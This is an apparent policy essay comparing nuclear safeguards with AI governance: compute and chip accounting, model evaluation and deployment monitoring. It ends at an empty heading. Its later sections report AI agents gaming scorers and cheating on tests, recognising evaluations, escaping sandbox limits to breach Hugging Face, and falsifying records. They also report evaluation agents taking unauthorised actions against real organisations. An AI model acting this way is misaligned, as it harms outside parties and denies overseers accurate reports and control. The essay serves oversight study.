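Leading models no longer always use more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. A regulator ranking the two by training compute alone would have treated GPT-4.5, the weaker model, as the greater concern. Total training compute can therefore mislead even when the models come from the same company in the same year. Epoch AI attributed the drop in compute to a shift in effort towards the later stages of training and expected it to be temporary, so the case doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

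Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A large part of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers. A law that counts only "training" would therefore need a rule for whether to count the attempts, including the failed ones the developer discards.

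Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute for each answer. If a company has its model write 100 answers to a question and picks the best, it uses about 100 times as much compute on the question and adds nothing to the training total. Ansari lists this among several ways a model's risk can change without further training. Fine-tuning is another gap in accounting for compute, since it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

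Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, creates a further loophole. A developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model below the threshold. This would evade a rule that covers only the compute used to train released models, but an inspector monitoring the data centre would still see the teacher's full training run.

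Training across several sites is a more direct threat to inspection. Ansari describes how a developer might conceal the training of BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The developer could divide the work into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP and give them to different cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, so the traffic between them would be hard to recognise.

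These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and researchers cited by Ansari think it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Mueller, also cited there, is more pessimistic, arguing that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. But spreading the work over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it takes. Inspectors who knew where nearly all the advanced chips were would still know which group of sites had enough for the job, even if no single site looked suspicious. Distributed training therefore undermines accounting for computation more than accounting for chips.

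Companies may also have legitimate reasons to connect several data centres. In an online discussion of a monitoring proposal presented by Naci, one reader asked whether the scheme would have to forbid such connections, since data could leave a monitored site for an unmonitored one. The reader suggested monitoring every site in the run and checking that the fingerprint of the data leaving one site matched that of the data arriving at another. That could work for a declared run, but only if all the sites were under the same system.

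### Instruments and what they reveal

Arms inspectors have sometimes used a physical signal to tell a banned object from a permitted one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. The article argues that AI has no comparable signal, because nothing on the outside of a model shows how it will behave. This is true of models, but a running data centre draws power, produces heat and moves data between chips, and each of these offers some evidence of what the chips are doing.

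Ansari reviews 20 methods that use hardware to monitor, verify or restrict AI development and rates how ready each one is. Eight of the ratings appear below, along with what an inspector could learn from each method and what the owner might not want to reveal.

| Method | Ansari's rating | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | How many chips are there, and of what type | Site layout and security |
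| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Customers' identities and the size of their projects |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | That a large cluster is running | When a developer is busiest |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who should have each chip | A country's total capacity |
| Remote location checks | Near-term in software | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | The location of sensitive sites |
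| Meters on the chip | Needs research and development | How many operations the chip has performed | The pace of a developer's work |
| Secure areas on the chip | Needs research and development | Which program ran | Trade secrets, if someone breaks the protection |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development | That a certain process produced a certain model | Samples of weights and training data |

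Most of the methods that are ready concern the chips or depend on cooperation from the chips' operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that inspectors could start physical visits immediately if they had access to the data centres.

A remote location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check fails if a thief extracts the chip's secret key and uses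 it in a computer somewhere else.

Methods for identifying the work itself are weaker. In one study, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were secret training runs, and the software had a 5% error rate in both directions, it would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Only about one alarm in six would be real. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide where to look, but they couldn't accuse a country of cheating on that basis. The study also took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

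A meter on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's internal software can access them. Petrie proposes spreading security circuits over the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The chip would stop working properly unless an authority renewed the allowances, so the circuits would also act as an off switch. Ansari expects many states to refuse to let foreigners control it.

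Secure areas on chips could show which program ran without revealing its contents. Companies already sell this technology to protect customers' data in the cloud. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, it can prove that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model is loaded. But the user has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American chip company, at least until the two sides agreed on a design both could examine. Current versions are also typically unsuitable for large-scale training of the most powerful models.

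Ansari argues for holding these devices to the IAEA's standard, under which tampering need not be impossible but should leave evidence that an inspector can find later. A government laboratory could alter the circuits of a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. A secret change at the design stage or in the factory is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip in a production run. The concentration that makes chips easy to count would also make such sabotage more effective.

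Time may be the largest obstacle. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop meters on the chip, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about 4 years after that. Had the companies started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then China may produce more advanced chips of its own, which could end the few companies' control over supply. Ansari notes that experts disagree on how far behind China is.

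*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The difference seems to come mainly from its plan to add special-purpose devices to existing data centres, which would avoid the wait for a new generation of chips. The plan also needs a neutral data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could examine secret material and release only the result.

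*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how such a check might work. The operator first commits to a record of every piece of computation, which makes the record hard to change afterwards. Inspectors then select some pieces at random and have trusted computers repeat them. If 1% of the records were false and a repeat always exposed a false one, 230 random checks would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. An operator who had trained a model but recorded the time as customer service would need to produce customer answers that matched the repeat. The scheme also includes physical monitoring and an account of the chips' resources, so that inspectors can check that the chips did nothing outside the record.

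The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by someone who says he is not an expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. Baker's hopes for verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) depended on governments preparing the methods in advance, and little of that preparation is complete.

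### Deciding what counts

Even excellent instruments need an agreement that defines what they should measure. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist who co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay, takes up this problem with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). He warns that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification, IAEA safeguards and arms control. Under an arms control treaty, each country checks whether the other is keeping to limits that both have accepted, such as a maximum number of weapons. Arms control verification has no general form, because each treaty has its own protocol.

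A global chip register would be closer to safeguards than to arms control, because inspectors would look for missing chips. An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs would be closer to arms control. Either country could break it using chips that never left their racks, so there might be no diversion for an IAEA-style inspector to find.

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows why. FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors* notes that the treaty counted every bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry many more, so the rule was inaccurate, but each side could count the other's bombers without looking inside them.

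Chip accounting would need similar conventions. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The hypothetical data centre could therefore have a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits or 2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits. The first figure was the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters with fast enough connections. Negotiators would have to choose one number format and accept that it fitted some chips badly. They would also have to decide whether to count older chips, which are slower but may still be useful in large numbers.

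Computation is harder to define because the agreement has to name an activity. Someone must decide where one training run ends and the next begins. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from a team that builds verification tools, lists some claims that a treaty might require a country to prove, such as that certain chips only run finished models, or that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can check several kinds of claim and others only one, so engineers need to know what governments want to verify before they build them. Reinforcement learning complicates the first claim, because this kind of training includes running the model to generate practice attempts.

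*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a possible agreement in which Washington and Beijing would each declare any training run above a certain size before it began. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are difficult to alter, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories. If the figures didn't match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. The agreement would only give each side warning, not cap capability. Daley considers this a more realistic bargain while both countries expect to keep developing AI.

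His main worry is that records detailed enough to show that a run was within the limits might also reveal how the developer trained the model. Less detailed records would protect that secret but leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI tools for analysing the records would not remove this trade-off, because they would help inspectors find violations and also help rivals work out what the records were meant to hide.

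Governments would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, though no seismologist had calculated either number. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Panda and McKeon agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology also set limits. An AI agreement might likewise cover chips, which are fairly easy to check, and leave out what people do with them.

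### The four tests for chips and for computation

Chips do well on the first test, whether outsiders can identify and count the object, because they are separate items and a factory can give each one a serial number. The opening balance is the weak point, because companies had sold millions of chips before any register existed. Inspectors would have to find these or wait for them to become obsolete, and efficiency gains could keep an old chip useful for longer than its owner expected.

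The second test is whether the object passes through few hands, and the answer depends on the stage. Nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, and the largest data centres belong to a small number of owners, but smaller clusters are much more numerous. If a chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. A thousand chips draw 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. A chip inspectorate would do best to concentrate on large sites and estimate the rest from sales records.

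Chips also meet the third test, independence, fairly well. Inspectors could count them on site and compare the count with the factory's production records, which don't come from the data centre's owner. The IAEA has no such outside record of the plutonium a reactor produces. A chip inspectorate wouldn't need to know what a model could do or who was using it.

Chips currently fail the fourth test, a legal duty to answer. American export rules restrict who may buy advanced chips, but no treaty obliges a state to declare the chips on its territory or let anyone count them. States could create that duty by agreement, as they did for nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues point out that even a count of chips might reveal sensitive information about a site, so governments would probably ask to exempt military data centres first.

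Accounting works less well for computing power than for nuclear material. Engineers can count operations, but the count means little until someone has defined a training run, and identical operations can serve different purposes. The largest runs still involve few organizations because they need large clusters. But as efficiency improves, any given capability will take less computing power and come within reach of more organizations, so a body that kept its threshold fixed would gradually lose track of the capabilities it was set up to monitor.

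The most serious weakness is the lack of independent verification. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. An international office for computation would need the operators' logs, the chip register to judge whether those logs were plausible, and test results to keep its threshold up to date. It could still notice a large gap between a cluster's capacity and its declared work, which might be reason enough for an inspection. But it couldn't tell from its own evidence whether the unaccounted-for hours had been used for a dangerous model, used for a weather forecast or left idle.

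Legal duties for computation are slightly more developed than those for chips, because the EU's AI Act already ties binding obligations to a compute threshold. The United States had a reporting rule under the 2023 executive order until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

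## Is model evaluation a separate task?

An institution governing AI would find it harder to detect model evaluations from outside than nuclear tests. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion without permission from the country that set it off, as the test-ban network did with North Korea's tests. Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks on ordinary servers, which from outside the building looks much the same as serving customers.

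Governments also care about nuclear tests and AI model evaluations for different reasons. States wrote the test-ban treaty to stop explosions, so its monitors only have to establish whether one took place, not how well the bomb worked. Governments want AI developers to test more, and they need to know the results.

A nuclear test produces measurements mainly for the engineers who built the weapon and placed instruments around it. An AI evaluator is in a similar position. Only the developer can supply the model before release, and whoever runs the test has to choose a version, a set of tools, a limit on effort and a scoring rule, each of which can change the result.

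### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and how to reach it by experimenting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

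The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record of a long game. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it acts.

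| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses set to "high", the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. The effort setting made a large difference to the score with the standard harness and almost none with OpenAI's features. The higher headline score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

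ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. A regulator worried about misuse should probably give more weight to the 99.9% result, since users can have those tools too. Developers know how much the set-up matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. A company could choose the favourable set-up to impress customers, or the other to stay below a regulator's limit.

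Scoring rules can matter as much as tools. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It is not the time the model itself spends running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

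*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

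The middle estimate is uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model's limit. The top of its range is more than five years of full-time work. There is a case for each scoring rule. An employer who wants honest work should treat cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal could regard the cheating as evidence of skill, although finding a fault in a test doesn't prove that the model could have done the task. If a regulator required extra safeguards above 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on the scoring rule.

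METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Evaluation results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the model finished in 6 of 10.

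Ten attempts are too few for a firm comparison. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, the later one would still have had at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. But the later checkpoint also completed another simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before, so the improvement was probably real. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than a rival model, while others saw a large advance. Epoch AI found that they disagreed partly because they were citing different versions.

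UK AISI also has to decide how much effort to allow a model. It measures effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On its simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The limited results understate what the models can do, but the limit is a useful convention, like the New START rule that counted every bomber as one warhead.

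### Showing that a model can't do something

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues against an "IAEA for AI" because evaluations can show that a model has a capability, such as taking over a simulated network, but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors verify physical facts, such as the number of centrifuges in a hall, and AI capabilities have no equivalent. The paper adds that people who verify AI capabilities must be as capable as what they inspect, which is not true of nuclear inspectors. An agency copied from the IAEA would therefore lack the kind of evidence that makes the IAEA credible.

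A run of failed attempts is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and may well report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions, tools and effort used in that test.

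Nuclear inspectors also work from samples, but they have a list of what they are sampling. The IAEA's formula for checking cans of plutonium depends on knowing how many cans there are and how many a thief would have to empty. Nobody can list every way to ask a model for something, or every tool someone might connect to it next year.

The paper makes the contrast a little too sharp, though. The IAEA can't prove that a country has no undeclared material either, which is why it could conclude for only some countries that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The claim about the inspector's ability is also too strong. UK AISI's staff can see whether a model has taken over their simulated network even if none of them could have done it as fast. They do need skill to build a task that is hard enough and to notice when a model has succeeded by cheating.

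Evaluators already need harder tests. UK AISI's set of shorter tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. The institute is now building harder tests with active defenders, which its simulated networks lacked. Until evaluators have such tests, they can say that a model is able to attack a small, weakly defended network, but not how it would perform against a well-defended one.

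### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises from cues in its task that it is probably being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but it could behave well only during tests, or hide an ability by answering badly.

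If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a good result could be much weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Her test always passes a well-behaved model and catches a misbehaving one 90% of the time. If the model passes, she can lower her estimate from 10% to about 1%. But if a misbehaving model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves perfectly, it will pass 82% of the time, and a pass lowers her estimate only to about 8%.

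A bad result is still informative, since a model has little reason to fake misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

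Governments may try to deceive nuclear inspectors, but plutonium weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. In AI, both the developer and the model could mislead the evaluator. Evaluators could check for this by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but they would need records from deployment monitoring. METR's assessment already depended on such records, because OpenAI had told it about incidents found by monitoring the model's use inside the company.

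### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an evaluation at OpenAI did damage outside the company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it reduced their safeguards to measure their underlying ability. The agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own, were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most of the harm came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

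METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

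The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get credit without a genuine solution. They already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. This danger differs from that of a model behaving well because it recognises a test. These agents recognised that they were in a test, but their reasoning about it made them behave worse.

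OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It ran this software on many of its large training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. One OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance.

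One company was responsible for both testing and monitoring, and the breach still happened where its monitoring didn't cover a test. Two separate institutions would have to take even more care to avoid such a gap.

Leaving the usual safeguards on would not solve the problem, even though OpenAI later found that the software and instructions around the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. An evaluation with those safeguards would measure the product, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them. OpenAI has instead extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

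Outside evaluators have had similar accidents. UK AISI ran a computer security challenge 122 times in July. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute catalogued 19 such actions. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the test realistic but had not explained how they could use it. The challenge started on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour.

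Irregular, a private testing company, told a model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The invented target's name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site.

Whoever evaluates an AI model also operates it, often with fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer gets, so a public institute can cause the same kind of harm as a developer. Evaluation and operation need joint rules on isolation, monitoring, who can stop a run, and how quickly to warn anyone affected. Nuclear testing is a useful comparison here, since fallout was one of the main reasons for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

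The investigation afterwards was hard for outsiders too. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the full report. The team therefore did not check OpenAI's claim about what its monitoring would have caught.

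### A boundary based on expertise

Even if evaluators can't measure a capability the way inspectors weigh plutonium, they might still form a separate institution because they have expertise that other bodies lack. Medical laboratories are separate in this way. A doctor acts on a laboratory's result without repeating the analysis, because laboratories follow common methods and check their results against each other.

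For AI, shared methods would begin with a standard report format. Evaluators would always state the checkpoint, the harness, the limit on effort, the number of attempts and how they treated cheating. Readers could then see that GPT-6 Astra's two scores don't contradict each other.

Reference tests would check the evaluators. Several institutes would run the same tasks on the same frozen model, so any large difference between their results would come from their methods or from chance. If four institutes got about 60% and a fifth got 95%, the others would want to know whether the fifth had used a better set-up or made a mistake.

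Under mutual recognition, governments would go further and agree to accept each other's results. A developer could then give sensitive access to one team instead of ten, and a small country could rely on a foreign report. But one member's poor evaluation could mislead all the others, so governments would probably insist on reference tests first.

Ten governments and institutions already work together on the first of these steps through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its present name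 after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups (UK AISI, 2026).

The network's work is mostly technical. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026) published a best-practice document on third-party evaluators. Members have also run joint tests that come close to the reference tests described above. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and computer security.

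Individual members add to this. America's CAISI has drafted best practices for automated tests. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings. UK AISI also publishes some of its testing software for anyone to use.

The network's members cooperate on how to measure, but they have no duty to accept one another's results. The American role is also uncertain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments and calls the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". The Australian government's list of participants in the language exercise includes no American institute. However, CAISI (2026) hosted the San Diego meeting and says it will keep taking part, while continuing to "advocate for U.S. interests". China is not a member, so the network can't give Washington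 and Beijing a common way to test each other's models.

Reference tests also have a technical weakness. Every institute needs the same tasks, but a published task soon loses its value because developers may train on it or models may find it online. In the Hugging Face case, some agents read the published description of their test and took its scoring details into account when planning. The institutes could publish their methods and keep the tasks secret, but they would then have to trust each other not to pass them to domestic companies.

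The institutes would also have to agree how much a developer may change a model before it needs another test. For AI medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer set out in advance which changes it may make, and other changes need a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* considers this the most transferable idea among the arrangements it examines, but warns that a capable AI system could exploit limits fixed in advance. A similar plan for a general-purpose model might allow a new safety filter but require another test after further training. The Mythos Preview results favour a strict version of such a plan, because a later checkpoint with the same name could do something the earlier one could not.

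### Could an evaluation institute stand on its own?

An evaluation institute can identify what it tested if the developer freezes a checkpoint and records its hash, but it can't count capabilities the way a chip inspector counts chips. Its findings would describe how one version performed under stated conditions, and a law based on them would have to specify those conditions as carefully as the passing score.

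The institute would deal with few companies as long as developers keep their model weights private. If a developer publishes its weights, any institute with enough chips can test the model without asking permission, but by then a warning can't stop the release.

Independence is more difficult to achieve. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR depended on OpenAI for two versions of the model, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the software. METR warned against treating the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. An institute that depends on a developer for access can still design its own tasks, judge the results independently and disagree with the developer about what they mean. This makes the case for a separate institute stronger than the case for a separate office that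 only adds up companies' own compute figures.

Britain and the United States still do not legally require companies to submit models for testing, and the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a company keeps internal. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the European Commission might have had no right to test it.

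## Can one body monitor AI in use?

A deployment monitor has to follow many versions of a model at once while people use them for whatever they like, whereas an evaluator can ask for one frozen version and choose the tasks. The closest equivalent in nuclear safeguards is the IAEA's surveillance between inspections, with cameras over storage pools and seals on containers. A pool stays in one place, and for most of the year nothing in it should move, but AI use is spread across many companies' servers and private computers, and each holder of records sees a different part of it.

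### Who holds the records

The developer has the fullest record when people use a closed model through its own website or app. It can see the account, the messages, the answers and any tools the model used. Outsiders usually see only what the developer gives them, and even METR's team inside Anthropic can't look at customer data. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no copy of their messages, so it can't search them later.

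Cloud companies' billing records don't normally show what customers did with the chips, so an outside body that noticed an unusually large customer would still have to ask what that customer was doing. If a customer uses a developer's model through the cloud company's own service, the messages may stay with the cloud company and never reach the developer.

A developer's own staff and automated tests leave records that usually only the developer can read. If an internal agent enters someone else's system, that system's owner may also have a record, but it shows requests from an unknown visitor and contains no information about the model or its instructions.

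When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, that user holds the only log and can turn logging off. A monitor could count downloads from public sites but not the copies people pass on, and it would learn how the model was used only from the effects of that use.

Sector regulators start from the effects of AI in use. A health regulator may hear about a wrong dose, and a banking regulator about an unfairly refused loan. Both can demand records from the firms they supervise, but someone who complains about a dose may not mention that a model recommended it.

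| Part of monitoring | Can outsiders identify and count the object? | Few hands? | Independent findings? | Legal duty to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage logs | Accounts and messages, but not dangerous purposes | Yes, for closed models | No, the developer controls the logs | Partly, under the EU's AI Act |
| Cloud records | Chips and hours, but not purposes | Mostly, for large users | Partly, as a check on what a developer declares | Mainly in specific investigations |
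| Internal use | Only if the developer declares it | Yes | No | Weak, since the Act may not cover unreleased models |
| Open-weight models on private machines | No | No | Only after visible harm | Only under general law |
| Harm in regulated sectors | The harm, but often not AI's part in it | Yes, within one sector | Yes, within one sector | Yes, for regulated firms |

AI use has no single place where inspectors can monitor it, as they can monitor uranium at an enrichment plant. A body with full access to one developer's logs would learn a lot about that developer's customers, but it could not track a customer who had switched to running an open-weight model at home.

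### Reading a billion people's messages

Even one company handles too many conversations for people to review. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose each user has only one conversation a week, one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each week the filter would flag 1,080 of the 1,200 dangerous conversations and about 1.2 million harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to review and reviewers worked 40 hours a week, the monitor would need about 2,500 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading harmless private conversations.

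That leaves out the businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its service for these businesses processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

An IAEA inspector has an easier job than someone monitoring AI use. If a camera shows a container moving when the operator declared no movement, the inspector has a discrepancy to investigate, and a broken seal also needs little interpretation. Someone monitoring AI use may see the same question about how a virus spreads from a student and from a person planning an attack.

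Privacy would remain a problem even if reviewers had unlimited time. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and companies paste in unpublished plans. A central archive of these messages would be valuable to any intelligence service, so few governments would let a foreign or international body collect their citizens' conversations. Cameras in a nuclear storage hall raise fewer privacy concerns because they record containers and a few employees who know about the cameras.

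A monitor could leave the messages with the developer and test the developer's filter instead. It might open ordinary accounts, hold 200 invented conversations that the filter should catch, and ask the developer which ones the filter flagged. If the developer listed 180, the filter would have caught 90% of this sample, and the monitor would not have read anyone's private messages. But the developer might recognise the test accounts, and the monitor would still rely on the developer to report the number of real cases.

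### The Medicare portal

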